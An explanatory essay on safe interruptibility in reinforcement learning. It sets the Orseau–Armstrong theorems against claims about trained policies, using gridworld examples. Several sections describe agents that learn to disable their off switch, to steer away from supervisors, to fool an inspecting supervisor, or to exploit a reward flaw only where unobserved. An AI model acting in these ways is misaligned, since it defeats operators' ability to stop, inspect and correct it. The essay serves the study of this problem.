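# Guarantees about training algorithms and guarantees about the policies they produce

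## What is the difference between a guarantee about training and a guarantee about a trained policy?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act. The program tries actions and receives a numerical score for the result, and a fixed formula then adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what the program observes. The policy is usually a neural network today.

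Safety researchers have proved theorems about some of these formulas. The best known are in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), where Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved that, for certain formulas and under certain conditions, repeatedly stopping an agent while it is still learning has no lasting effect on what it learns. This is a guarantee about training, which people easily mistake for a guarantee about the trained policy. A guarantee about the trained policy would be a statement about one finished agent, for instance that it will leave its off switch alone.

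### A warehouse robot with an off switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small simulated worlds, laid out on grids, for testing whether learning agents behave safely. In one of them, a robot has to cross a warehouse to a goal tile. The short route runs down a narrow corridor where people work. On one tile of that corridor, there is a 50% chance that the robot's off switch stops it until the session ends. The robot can disable the off switch by stepping on a button elsewhere on the floor, but that route is longer.

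A *state* describes the situation at one moment, which here means the tile the robot occupies and whether its off switch still works. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. The *reward* is a number the robot receives after each action, −1 for every step, to encourage speed, and +50 for reaching the goal. A session, or *episode*, ends at the goal or after 100 steps. A *policy* assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action.

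Training aims at a high total of rewards over the episode, the *return*. Many systems shrink later rewards by a *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the 50 points for arriving are worth about 30 at the start if the robot arrives on the sixth step, and about 16 if it arrives on the twelfth. Leike and colleagues define the warehouse without a discount, and the sums below are also undiscounted.

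The *value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking it and then following a given policy. Suppose the corridor route takes 6 steps and the button route takes 12. In the corridor, the robot has a 50% chance of being stopped by the switch. It earns 50 − 6 = 44 if it gets through and −100 if it is stopped, so taking the corridor has a value of −28. If it takes the button route, it always earns 50 − 12 = 38. The policy with the highest return therefore disables the off switch, even though the reward function has no term for the switch. Leike and colleagues regard this as the wrong outcome. They measure it with a second score, hidden from the robot, that matches the reward on episodes without an interruption.

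### How training produces a policy

During training, such a robot's *update rule* runs repeatedly, often millions of times. Each time, it uses a small piece of experience (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) to adjust an estimate slightly. Training leaves the engineers with a policy, which they can freeze, copy and deploy. Some agents keep learning while people use them, and Orseau and Armstrong had chiefly these in mind. Such an agent still has one current policy at any moment, and that policy determines whether the robot steps on the button.

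Q-learning, a common update rule, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s. When the robot takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, the rule replaces the old estimate with

(1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1 and the maximum runs over all actions a′ in the new state. The update counts the best next action, whatever the robot actually does next. This makes Q-learning *off-policy*: it learns the value of one policy (always take the best action) while the robot follows another (explore, blunder, get stopped). An *on-policy* rule learns the value of the policy that the robot is really following. Sarsa, the usual example, has the same formula with the action really taken next in place of the maximum.

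Q-learning and Sarsa update their estimates differently when the off switch stops the robot in the corridor. If the robot is stopped on the switch's tile, where the current estimates are 47 for going forward and −97 for standing still, Q-learning moves its estimate for the previous step towards −1 + 47 = 46, the correct value for a robot that is never stopped. Sarsa moves its estimate towards −1 − 97 = −98. Because the switch stops the robot on half of all passages, Sarsa's estimate hovers around −26, so it rates the route by way of the button higher.

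The labels "on-policy" and "off-policy" are only a rough guide to which learning rules ignore interruptions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes an on-policy version of Sarsa that also ignores them, because it draws the next action from the robot's own policy instead of using the action the robot was made to take.

In the simplest case, the estimates are stored in a table with one entry for each action in each state. The gridworlds have at most 100 tiles, so with four moves and a switch that either works or does not, the table needs at most 800 numbers. Changing one number leaves the others unchanged, and an engineer could print the table and read off what the robot does in every state. A robot that steers by camera has far too many possible states for a table. Its engineers instead use *function approximation*, in which a neural network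 computes the values, or the actions directly, using a shared set of numbers called weights. Each update to the weights shifts the network's output for many states at once. The network also produces outputs for states the robot has never met, and engineers have no table in which to look those outputs up.

### Three claims about the off switch

Suppose an engineer reports that the warehouse robot is safe to interrupt. The report could mean any of the following:

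- (a) The update rule does not learn from interruptions.
- (b) The trained policy does not disable the switch in any situation of a stated class.
- (c) The trained policy has no objective that disabling the switch would serve.

Claim (a) is about an algorithm, not a particular robot. The claim is that in every run of the update rule, in any environment that meets the assumptions and with any permitted pattern of interruptions, the estimates end up where they would have without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong's theorems are of this type, and they describe the limit of endless learning.

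Claim (b) is about a single policy. It holds if, for every situation s in a class C, the probability that the policy goes on to disable the switch is zero or below some small stated number. How the policy was produced doesn't matter, and an engineer could have written it by hand. The claim depends heavily on the choice of C, because "any warehouse with a button in it" is a far larger class than "this warehouse, from any starting tile". Until C is specified, there is little to check.

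Claim (c) is that disabling the switch would not advance any objective that might be driving the policy's behaviour. This is harder to satisfy than it looks. If the network's behaviour is driven by an internal target such as "get to the goal tile quickly", then disabling the switch would advance that target, as the sums above show, and the claim fails even if the robot never disables the switch.

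Claim (a) does not guarantee claim (b), even for a perfect table. If we move the button onto the only shortest route to the goal, a robot that has learned nothing from interruptions takes that route and disables its off switch in every episode. Claim (b) can also hold without claim (a). Suppose the button is back in its original place, but the off switch stops the robot on one passage in a hundred instead of one in two. The corridor is then worth 0.99 × 44 − 0.01 × 100 = 42.56, while the route by way of the button is worth 38, so even a robot that takes full account of interruptions leaves the button alone.

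Some of the confusion comes from the wording. When it announced the theorems, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote that the agent "should act just as though it will never experience any further interruptions". This describes the policy that learning converges to, though it can sound like a claim about what the agent believes or wants. MIRI also presented interruptibility as an attempt to formalize one part of corrigibility, the broader property of helping operators correct or replace the agent and not resisting them.

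The term "interruptibility" has since also come to describe a requirement on finished systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, where the agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. This is much closer to claim (b), though it is partly a requirement on the robot's surroundings. The document advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. A robot whose button is under a locked cover would meet the no-tampering condition even if its policy would disable the button with the cover off.

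### What would count as evidence

Claim (a) covers infinitely many runs, so the natural evidence for it is a proof, though experiments can add support. Langlois and Everitt trained agents with four algorithms in the off-switch warehouse and repeated the training 15 times. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa mostly produced policies that leave the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, a method that tries out whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward, produced policies that head for the button. Their theory predicts these results. But individual runs of the modified Sarsa wavered between the two behaviours. Langlois and Everitt think this was probably because they had fixed the learning rate, while the convergence proof requires it to shrink. An engineer who stopped such a run at the wrong moment would get a policy that disables the switch.

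How the engineers record an interruption also matters. If they record it as "stood still", Q-learning treats standing still as another action, and the interruption has no separate effect on what it learns. If they record it as "went forward, did not move", Q-learning treats the blockage as a feature of the warehouse floor and learns to avoid it. Langlois and Everitt make this point about a related gridworld, where they want the agent to take the disturbance into account.

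Evidence for claim (b) has to come from the finished policy, either through tests in situations from the class C or through a proof that covers all of C. If the robot disables the switch in even one situation in C, the claim is false, however sound the theorem about its training. Good behaviour in one part of a class does not guarantee good behaviour in the rest. Langlois and Everitt built another small world in which a supervisor first runs the agent's policy in simulation, and aborts the real task if the policy exploits a flaw in the reward there. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced a policy that does the task properly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality, so testing only in simulation would not have revealed the problem.

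Claim (c) is the hardest to find evidence for. Many objectives would produce the same path in the robot's usual warehouse, so watching it there can't settle the claim. If the goal tile has always been beside the loading door, the robot's behavior fits both "reach the goal tile" and "reach the door", and distinguishing them requires a warehouse where the tile and the door are apart. If the robot moves competently there but goes to the door, researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Evidence could also come from inside the network, if researchers found a representation of a target and showed that changing it changes where the robot goes. It may even be unclear whether there is an objective to find. Nothing in a table of 800 numbers represents a goal, yet "gets to the goal tile quickly" can predict the robot's moves very well.

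### Disposition and learned objective

Claim (b) describes a *disposition*, which is what a policy would do across a range of situations, including ones that never come up. A glass is fragile even while it stands in the cupboard, and a robot may likewise be disposed to press the button whenever the corridor is crowded, even if the corridor has never been crowded. Claim (c) is about a *learned objective*, which is a proposed explanation of the disposition. It is the goal, if there is one, that best accounts for the policy's behaviour or that the network represents internally, and it may differ from the reward that the engineers used in training.

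A policy can have the right disposition over C and still have an objective that the button would serve. For example, a robot whose network does steer towards quick delivery may leave the button alone throughout C because the detour would always take longer than the interruptions do, or because its training gave it no way to learn what the button is for. Claim (b) is then true and claim (c) false. The good behaviour is real, but it depends on facts about C that a new floor plan could change. Claim (c) can also be true while claim (b) is false, because a robot with no objective that the button would serve may roll over it by accident.

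If a robot will work in only one warehouse, its operator may need nothing beyond claim (b), provided that C covers that warehouse. Claim (c) matters when the robot will meet situations that nobody has listed, because knowing its objective gives some basis for predicting what it will do there.

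## What do the safe interruptibility theorems prove?

Orseau and Armstrong open with the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. Carrying has the higher reward because the boxes outside matter more to the owner. It rains half the time, and if it rains while the robot is outside, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for carrying boxes is then 0.5. A robot that learns from all its experience, including the shutdowns, will therefore stay inside and sort, although the owner's priorities have not changed.

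The reward in this example is correct for the task, and Orseau and Armstrong assume a correct reward throughout. They want to remove the distortion caused by the person's interventions. They warn that simply deleting the interrupted episodes from the robot's experience is likely to introduce another bias.

### The interruption scheme

Their solution is to make the interruption part of the agent. If the shutdown were an event in the warehouse, like a jammed door, the robot would learn to plan around it. Instead, a second policy takes over the robot's actions for a while, and the record of the robot's experience shows only that it took those actions. An *interruption scheme* has three parts:

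- The *initiation function* I takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a number between 0 and 1. It might return 1 when the operator sends a stop signal, or when a sensor finds the robot on the verge of a cliff.
- The *interruption policy* πᴵᴺᵀ chooses the actions during the interruption, such as standing still or stepping back from the cliff.
- The *bound* θₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that can change with the time step t. The interruption policy takes over with probability θₜ · I.

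Let π be the policy that the agent follows when nobody interrupts it, which Orseau and Armstrong call the *base policy*. After a history h, the agent takes action a with probability

θₜ I(h) · πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) · π(a | h)

This mixture is the *interruptible policy*.

θₜ is the probability that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the stop button, not how often people press it. At θₜ = 0.9, the agent ignores one press in ten. The proofs need the agent to ignore some presses because, if an interruption always took effect in some state, the agent would never try any other action there, and its estimates for those actions would stay wrong. Orseau and Armstrong therefore allow θₜ to start below 1 and require it to rise to 1, so the agent obeys every press only in the limit.

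### The definition

Suppose the interrupted agent has produced a history up to step t, and all interruptions then stop. Let V*ₜ be the expected return from then on of the best policy for the uninterrupted task, and let Vₜ be that of the agent's own base policy. The difference V*ₜ − Vₜ is the expected return the agent would lose by following what it has learned so far instead of the best policy.

A base policy is *safely interruptible* if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence θₜ rising to 1 for which this loss disappears. In the strong version of this definition, the loss itself goes to zero with probability 1. In the weak version, only the average loss over the first t steps goes to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become increasingly rare.

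Orseau and Armstrong compare the two policies along the agent's actual history because, in a general environment, an agent can make mistakes that it cannot undo. A robot that has driven off a cliff should not count as a failed learner forever if it now acts as well as any agent could in its situation.

The definition allows a bias from interruptions at any stage of training, provided that the bias disappears in the limit, and the theorems give no rate at which it fades. The definition also uses the best *uninterrupted* policy as its standard, even if that policy's route crosses the button that disables the off switch.

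An interruption here overrides the agent's actions but does not change its reward. MIRI's "New paper: 'Safely interruptible agents'" (2016) contrasts this with utility indifference, an earlier proposal for systems that neither resist nor invite changes to their goals.

Engineers can make an agent safely interruptible with little extra work by training it without interruptions until it has the optimal policy, then adding the interruption scheme. The optimal policy trivially meets the definition because it has no loss. Safe interruptibility is harder to achieve when people need to interrupt the agent while it is still learning, for instance because its surroundings keep changing.

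### A two-state example

An agent that does as well as possible *given* the interruptions can fail to meet the definition of safe interruptibility, as Orseau and Armstrong prove with a two-state environment. In state s₁, action a gives a reward of 1 and takes the agent to s₂, while action b gives 0.9 and leaves it in s₁. In s₂, action a gives 1 and action b gives 0. Interruptions occur only in s₂, where they force the agent to take b. The discount factor is 0.5.

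Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take a. It earns 1 at every step, so its value is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2

Now suppose that θ is at least 0.5. An agent that keeps taking a still earns 1 on the first step. On the second step it is in s₂, where it earns 1 with probability at most 0.5 and otherwise nothing. Even if we generously credit it with a full reward of 1 on every step after that, its value is at most

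1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75

An agent that always takes b never leaves s₁. It earns 0.9 every time, which gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

So the policy that collects the most reward under interruptions stays in s₁ forever, where no interruption can occur. It avoids s₂ only because interruptions reduce the reward the agent can collect there. If the interruptions stopped, this policy would still be worth 1.8, while the best policy would be worth 2. The loss of 0.2 is the same at every step, so the policy is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense.

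### The term that lets interruptions in

One term of a learning agent's update rule determines whether it ends up with the policy worth 2 or the one worth 1.8. Q-learning and Sarsa both move the old estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for an action a′ in the next state s′, but they select a′ differently.

| Update rule | Target | Next action a′ |
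|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) | The action with the highest estimate |
| Sarsa | r + γ · Q(s′, a′) | The action that the agent really takes, including any that an interruption forces on it |
| Safe Sarsa | r + γ · Q(s′, a′) | A fresh draw from the agent's base policy |

Safe Sarsa is Orseau and Armstrong's modification. It changes only the update, and the agent still does what the interruption policy dictates.

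The consequences are easiest to see in the equations that the estimates satisfy once learning has settled down. For Q-learning, with E standing for the average over possible next states, the equation is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

For Sarsa under interruptions, it is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ θ I(s′) · Q(s′, πᴵᴺᵀ) + (1 − θ I(s′)) · max Q(s′, a′) ]

where Q(s′, πᴵᴺᵀ) is the average estimate for the actions that the interruption policy would take in s′. All three parts of the interruption scheme appear in Sarsa's equation. None of them appears in Q-learning's, so its solution cannot depend on them.

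In the two-state example, Q-learning's estimates in s₁ settle at 2 for action a and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for action b, so the agent takes a. Sarsa's estimates settle at no more than 1.75 for a and at 1.8 for b, so the agent takes b.

Q-learning also learns from what happens during an interruption. When an interruption forces the agent to take b in s₂, the agent updates its estimate for b in s₂, which does no harm because b does pay 0 there. Interruptions change how often the agent updates each entry in the table, but not the value at which the entry settles, provided that the updates never stop.

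### What the proofs assume

The results for Q-learning and the two versions of Sarsa require the following assumptions, most of which ensure that the updates continue.

- The environment is a Markov decision process, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. It has finitely many states and actions.
- The environment is *communicating*: the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time. This excludes mistakes that the agent cannot undo.
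- Rewards stay within fixed limits.
- For every state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n on the nth update satisfies this. A constant rate of 0.1 does not, because its squares also add up to infinity.
- The base policy becomes *greedy* in the limit, choosing the action with the highest estimate and exploring at random less and less often.
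- In spite of the interruptions, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The initiation function and the interruption policy also depend only on the current state, though Orseau and Armstrong add that this assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. The agent stores its estimates in a table, which is one reason the theorems do not carry over directly to neural networks. The theorems do not require the reward to be correct. If it is wrong, the agent still converges to the best uninterrupted policy for that wrong reward.

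The last two items on the list pull against each other, and θₜ has to leave room for both. Orseau and Armstrong give a schedule that works. On the nth visit to a state, the agent explores at random with probability c/√n and obeys an interruption with probability 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. If there are m actions, the chance that the agent tries any particular one on that visit is at least

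(1/m) · (c/√n) · (c′/√n) = cc′/(mn)

The sum of 1/n over all n is infinite, so the agent tries every action infinitely often. If the probability of disobedience shrank as 1/n instead of 1/√n, the bound would shrink as 1/n^1.5, whose sum is finite, and the argument would fail. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether another argument would allow θₜ to rise faster.

Under this schedule with c′ = 1, the agent ignores one stop signal in ten after 100 visits to a state and one in a hundred after 10,000. Another schedule, θₜ = 1 − c′/log t, depends only on time, and with c′ = 1 the agent still ignores about 7% of signals after a million steps. A smaller c′ makes the agent obey more stop signals from the start, but it also slows exploration in the states where people interrupt it.

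### The results

Under these assumptions, Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense. The agent updates every entry in its Q-table infinitely often, so the table converges to the solution of the Q-learning equation. The base policy becomes greedy with respect to that table, which makes it the best uninterrupted policy, and the loss goes to zero.

Sarsa is not safely interruptible, even in the weak sense. Its estimates also converge, but to the solution of the equation that includes the interruptions, and the two-state example shows that the resulting policy can be wrong. Sarsa therefore has no general guarantee, but in many environments the interruptions are too rare or affect reward too little to change which action has the highest estimated value, and Sarsa then learns the same policy as Q-learning.

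Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible in the strong sense. Its target uses the base policy's action, so the interruptions do not appear in the update equation, and the proof for Q-learning applies with small changes.

The fourth result is about a much more powerful agent. Some writers had argued that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because being shut down lowers its expected reward, and Orseau and Armstrong wanted a counterexample. They used an agent designed by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. It goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments, finds the first one that fits its experience so far, and follows the best policy for that environment. From time to time it takes a burst of random actions instead. The more obvious choice was AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, but AIXI does not explore enough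 to be asymptotically optimal.

Orseau and Armstrong made the bursts more frequent. A burst starts at step t with a probability of about 1/(2√t), where the original agent used 1/t, and lasts for log t steps. They proved that this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense, with θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). If the agent has settled on a wrong model that reduces its reward, some bounded sequence of actions would expose the error. With probability 1, the bursts lead the agent to perform such a sequence without interruption infinitely often, so it cannot stay settled on the wrong model. With the original, rarer bursts, θₜ would have had to rise as slowly as 1 − 1/log log t, and the agent would still ignore 38% of signals after a million steps.

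This result is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent reward-seeking agent must resist interruption. It is of little use to engineers, because the agent requires an impossible computation and the theorem covers only environments without randomness.

Orseau and Armstrong also said it was unclear whether all algorithms could easily be made safely interruptible, and named policy search, which adjusts the policy directly without using a table of values. They set aside interruptions that the agent can predict, such as a shutdown every night at two o'clock. An operator would want the robot to prepare for these by putting down whatever it is carrying, but an agent that acts as if no interruption will ever come does not do that.

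### Several agents, and an adversary

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extends safe interruptibility to groups of agents that learn at the same time. Its definition requires each update to be independent of the interruptions. Q-learning agents meet this requirement if each one observes the actions of all the others. They fail if each one sees only its own actions, because the other agents' interruptions then look like part of the environment. Discarding every step on which any agent was interrupted fixes this.

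The paper's example is two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the car in front, often brakes by hand, which slows both cars down. The car behind learns to follow so closely that Adam no longer dares to brake. The cars have learned to avoid interruptions even though Adam's brake still works.

*Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Aslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) adds an adversarial third party who tries to put the agent in danger. The designer must then trade off the probability that the agent follows the optimal policy in the limit against the probability that it escapes a dangerous situation the adversary creates.

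### Two deep learning agents in 2017

Leike and colleagues ran the first well-known test with neural networks, in the off-switch warehouse. They trained Rainbow and A2C, two agents that were recent at the time. Rainbow is an elaborate version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a network, and A2C is an on-policy method that adjusts the policy directly. Both networks were tiny by later standards, with two hidden layers of 100 units each. The researchers trained each agent from 20 different random starting points, for a million steps per run, and dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was unstable.

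A2C learned to detour to the button and disable its off switch. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as the theory for Q-learning would suggest, but only after a small change to the code. When an interruption overrode the agent's move, the learning update had to use the move that was executed ("up") instead of the one the agent had proposed ("left"). The theorem assumes this, but a programmer could easily get it wrong.

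In a companion task, called *whisky and gold*, the agent has to reach a gold coin worth 50 points, and on the way it can earn 5 points by drinking a flask of whisky. After drinking, it takes random actions 90% of the time and needs much longer to reach the gold. Here the agent *should* learn from the disturbance and leave the whisky alone. Rainbow drank the whisky, but it walked around the flask when Leike and colleagues replaced its Q-learning update with a Sarsa update.

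Rainbow's behaviour also depended on an implementation detail. The standard version adds up the rewards from several real steps before it uses its own estimates, so its learning target partly depends on the actions actually taken. With three such steps, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Leike and colleagues set the number to one to keep the algorithm fully off-policy. An engineer who used the usual setting would have had an agent described as "Q-learning" that partly learned from interventions.

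### The objective that an algorithm solves

The version of Sarsa that ignores interruptions is on-policy, so it is an exception to the simple rule these results suggest, that off-policy algorithms ignore interventions and on-policy algorithms do not. Langlois and Everitt explained the exception with a model that covers far more than interruptions.

Their *modified-action Markov decision process* is an ordinary Markov decision process plus a function, P(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is actually executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the *virtual* policy and the resulting behaviour the *empirical* policy. The function can represent Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions, but also a worn motor, errors from compressing a network to fit a small chip, or a filter that blocks certain moves.

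The function can also depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in other states. For example, it could describe a supervisor who inspects the inside of the agent's network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied with what they find.

They then took three objectives from the reinforcement learning literature: reward maximization, Bellman optimality and policy value. They extended policy value to modified actions in two ways, one using a next action drawn from the virtual policy and the other using the action executed, which makes four objectives in all. In an ordinary environment, where the agent's chosen actions are always executed, all four lead to the same optimal policies, so there is usually no need to distinguish them. When something modifies the actions, the four objectives no longer all lead to the same optimal policies.

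| Objective | What the solution satisfies | Example | Response to modified actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | The policy earns the highest return that is really available | Evolution strategies | Takes full account of them |
| Bellman optimality | Values assume the best action in the next state | Q-learning | Ignores them |
| Virtual policy value | Values assume an action drawn from the virtual policy in the next state | Virtual Sarsa | Ignores them |
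| Empirical policy value | Values assume the action really executed in the next state | Empirical Sarsa | Accounts for them in later steps, ignores them in the current one |

Virtual Sarsa has the same update as Safe Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa is standard Sarsa. Modifications do not affect Q-learning's objective, because the function P does not appear in the Bellman optimality equation. The equation and its solution are therefore the same as for the environment without modifications.

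The equation that an algorithm solves in the limit predicts its behaviour in the last column, but whether the algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, yet it ignores modifications just as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies, which Langlois and Everitt also count as on-policy, respond to modifications, but differently from each other.

For the algorithms that use a table, they prove this with a single convergence theorem. It covers any update of the form above in which the rule for choosing the next action a′ converges over time. If the corresponding equation has a solution, the solution is unique and the estimates converge to it. The theorem still requires the conditions on learning rates and infinite visits. Langlois and Everitt assume infinite visits because no general method can ensure them when the modification is arbitrary. For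 example, taking occasional random actions doesn't ensure them if a filter always blocks those actions.

Empirical Sarsa's equation sometimes has no solution. In one example, an agent faces a single decision with three actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same decision. A supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty.

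Suppose the policy always takes action 1. Action 3 then has a higher estimated value, 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and its value stays higher as long as the policy is not certain to choose it. Once the policy is certain to choose action 3, the supervisor steps in, the value of action 3 drops to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and action 1 has the higher value again. No policy is consistent with its own estimates, so the algorithm has no policy to converge to.

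### Two ways around a supervisor

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways in which a learned policy can get around a modification. It can steer towards states where the modification does not apply, by disabling an off switch or hiding from a camera, in which case the algorithm has an *adversarial state incentive*. It can also defeat the modification directly, for example by taking a form that looks harmless to the supervisor who inspects it, in which case the algorithm has an *adversarial policy incentive*. They cite earlier work in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained filter on its actions.

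Reward maximization creates both incentives. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither. Empirical Sarsa has only the state incentive, so it may learn to avoid a supervised state, but once there, it chooses its action as if nobody would override it.

These results cover a wider range of interventions than Orseau and Armstrong's, since the supervisor may react to any feature of the policy. However, they apply only to finite environments and have no counterpart to the universal agent.

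### The switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the theory on Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa, using tables of values, and on an evolution strategy, using a table of action preferences. In the off-switch warehouse, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa mostly left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy headed for the button. They also ran the four algorithms on a smaller version of whisky and gold, with a grid of four tiles by two. After the agent drank, a random action biased away from the goal replaced its own 90% of the time.

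The results were the reverse of those for the switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it. The main text reports 15 training runs for each algorithm in each of these two worlds and an appendix reports 10, but both describe the same pattern in the final policies.

The property that keeps a safely interruptible algorithm from learning to avoid interruptions by its operator can therefore also keep it from learning to avoid damage to the agent. If an engineer picks Q-learning so that a robot will not learn to resist being switched off, the robot will also not learn to protect its motors when wear in them shows up as a difference between the commanded and the executed action.

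The engineer can sometimes get both results by recording the two disturbances differently. Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky if the record contains the action the agent chose after drinking, rather than the random action that replaced it. This works only when the modification depends solely on the current state and the action chosen there. If a supervisor's changes depend on the agent's whole policy, the engineer cannot treat them as part of the environment.

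The experiments also departed from the theorems in ways that are typical of practice. All three algorithms with value estimates kept exploring 10% of the time, although the proof for Virtual Sarsa requires exploration to die out. Langlois and Everitt say that this made no difference to the final policies in these worlds. In the off-switch warehouse, they replaced the shrinking learning rate, for which the theorem holds, with a constant 0.1. They found that the shrinking rate was too slow to use even on this small grid, because the low value of being stopped forever took extremely long to spread through the table.

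### Cheating in simulation

Their third environment, *Simulation-Oversight*, is the world mentioned earlier, where a supervisor aborts the real task if the policy exploits a flaw in the reward when run in simulation. Orseau and Armstrong's scheme leaves out this kind of power. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. The reward for doing the task properly is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting the flaw adds 1 point in either case, and an abort subtracts 3.

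All 100 training runs for a given algorithm ended in the same policy. The expected rewards in the table follow from the payoffs.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
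| Evolution strategy | Reality | Does the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and did the task properly everywhere would earn 1.8 in expectation. None of the four algorithms ended training with this behaviour. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa started with it, because of the order in which the program broke ties between equal estimates, but training led them to policies that earned less.

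Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn that exploiting the flaw in reality is worth 3. They don't account for the supervisor, and they incur the penalty repeatedly. Empirical Sarsa's estimates include the penalty when it chooses where to go, so it chooses the simulation. If it ends up in reality by chance, it still tries to exploit the flaw, because its update leaves out the modification of the current action. The evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more training data than the others to learn its policy.

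Here the reward was wrong, so the assumption behind the safe interruptibility theorems did not hold, and the algorithms that ignore oversight, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, learned to cheat. Despite their very low scores, Langlois and Everitt consider these two arguably the best of the four for an operator, because they cheat in the simulation, where the supervisor sees it. The engineers can then tell from the repeated aborted tasks that something is wrong with the reward.

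## Where does the step from the theorem to a trained network fail?

The step succeeds in one case, when the agent stores its estimates in a finite table and keeps trying every action in every state forever. Each of Q-learning's estimates then converges to the correct value for the uninterrupted task. The agent then takes the action with the highest value in each state, so the theorem determines the whole trained policy. An engineer who knows the warehouse and the reward could calculate that policy before training starts and check whether it disables the off switch.

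Only ties remain unresolved. If two routes to the goal both take six steps and the button lies on one of them, both are worth 44. Whether the robot disables its switch then depends on how the program breaks ties.

Two robots that start tabular Q-learning with different tables finish with the same one. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, prove a bound on the error of tabular Q-learning in which the contribution of the starting values shrinks towards zero as training continues.

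### Shared weights

Since a neural network's estimates share one set of weights, an update can also change the estimate that it used as its target. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate the danger with an example that has two states and a single weight w. The estimated value is w in the first state and 2w in the second. The first state leads to the second and every reward is zero, so the correct weight is zero. An update for the first state changes w by an amount proportional to

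γ · 2w − w = (2γ − 1)w

If γ is above 0.5, this pushes w away from zero. With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, and 100 such updates in a row make it about 2,200 times as large. An on-policy agent avoids this because it updates the second state several times for each update to the first, and those updates pull w back. An off-policy agent may not update the second state often enough.

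Researchers call the combination behind this failure the *deadly triad*: function approximation, off-policy learning, and *bootstrapping*, which means updating an estimate from other estimates. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), any two of the three are safe together. In 1995 Baird published a six-state example in which all three together make Q-learning's weights grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that deep Q-learning also combines all three. So the off-policy updates that let Q-learning ignore interruptions also help make it unstable once a network replaces the table.

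The instability is milder in practice than in these examples. Van Hasselt's team trained variants of deep Q-learning on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. Given the rewards and discount factor, no true value could exceed 100. The estimates did not grow without limit in any run, but 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning produced estimates above 100. The estimates often passed a million before coming back down.

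Two remedies made such values rarer. One is a *target network*, a copy of the network that supplies the learning targets and changes only occasionally. The other is to add up the real rewards from several steps before using an estimate. But Leike and colleagues had to switch off this second remedy in Rainbow, because it allows interventions to affect the learning target. An engineer who uses it to stabilize training weakens the property that the theorem is about.

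Since Baird's warning, theorists have also proved a guarantee for *linear* Q-learning, where each estimate is a weighted sum of features of the situation. Building on a 2024 result by Meyn, Liu and colleagues prove that the weights end up within a bounded set if the agent chooses its actions in a particular randomized way. This is much weaker than the result for tables, because it does not show that the estimates settle down or come close to the correct values.

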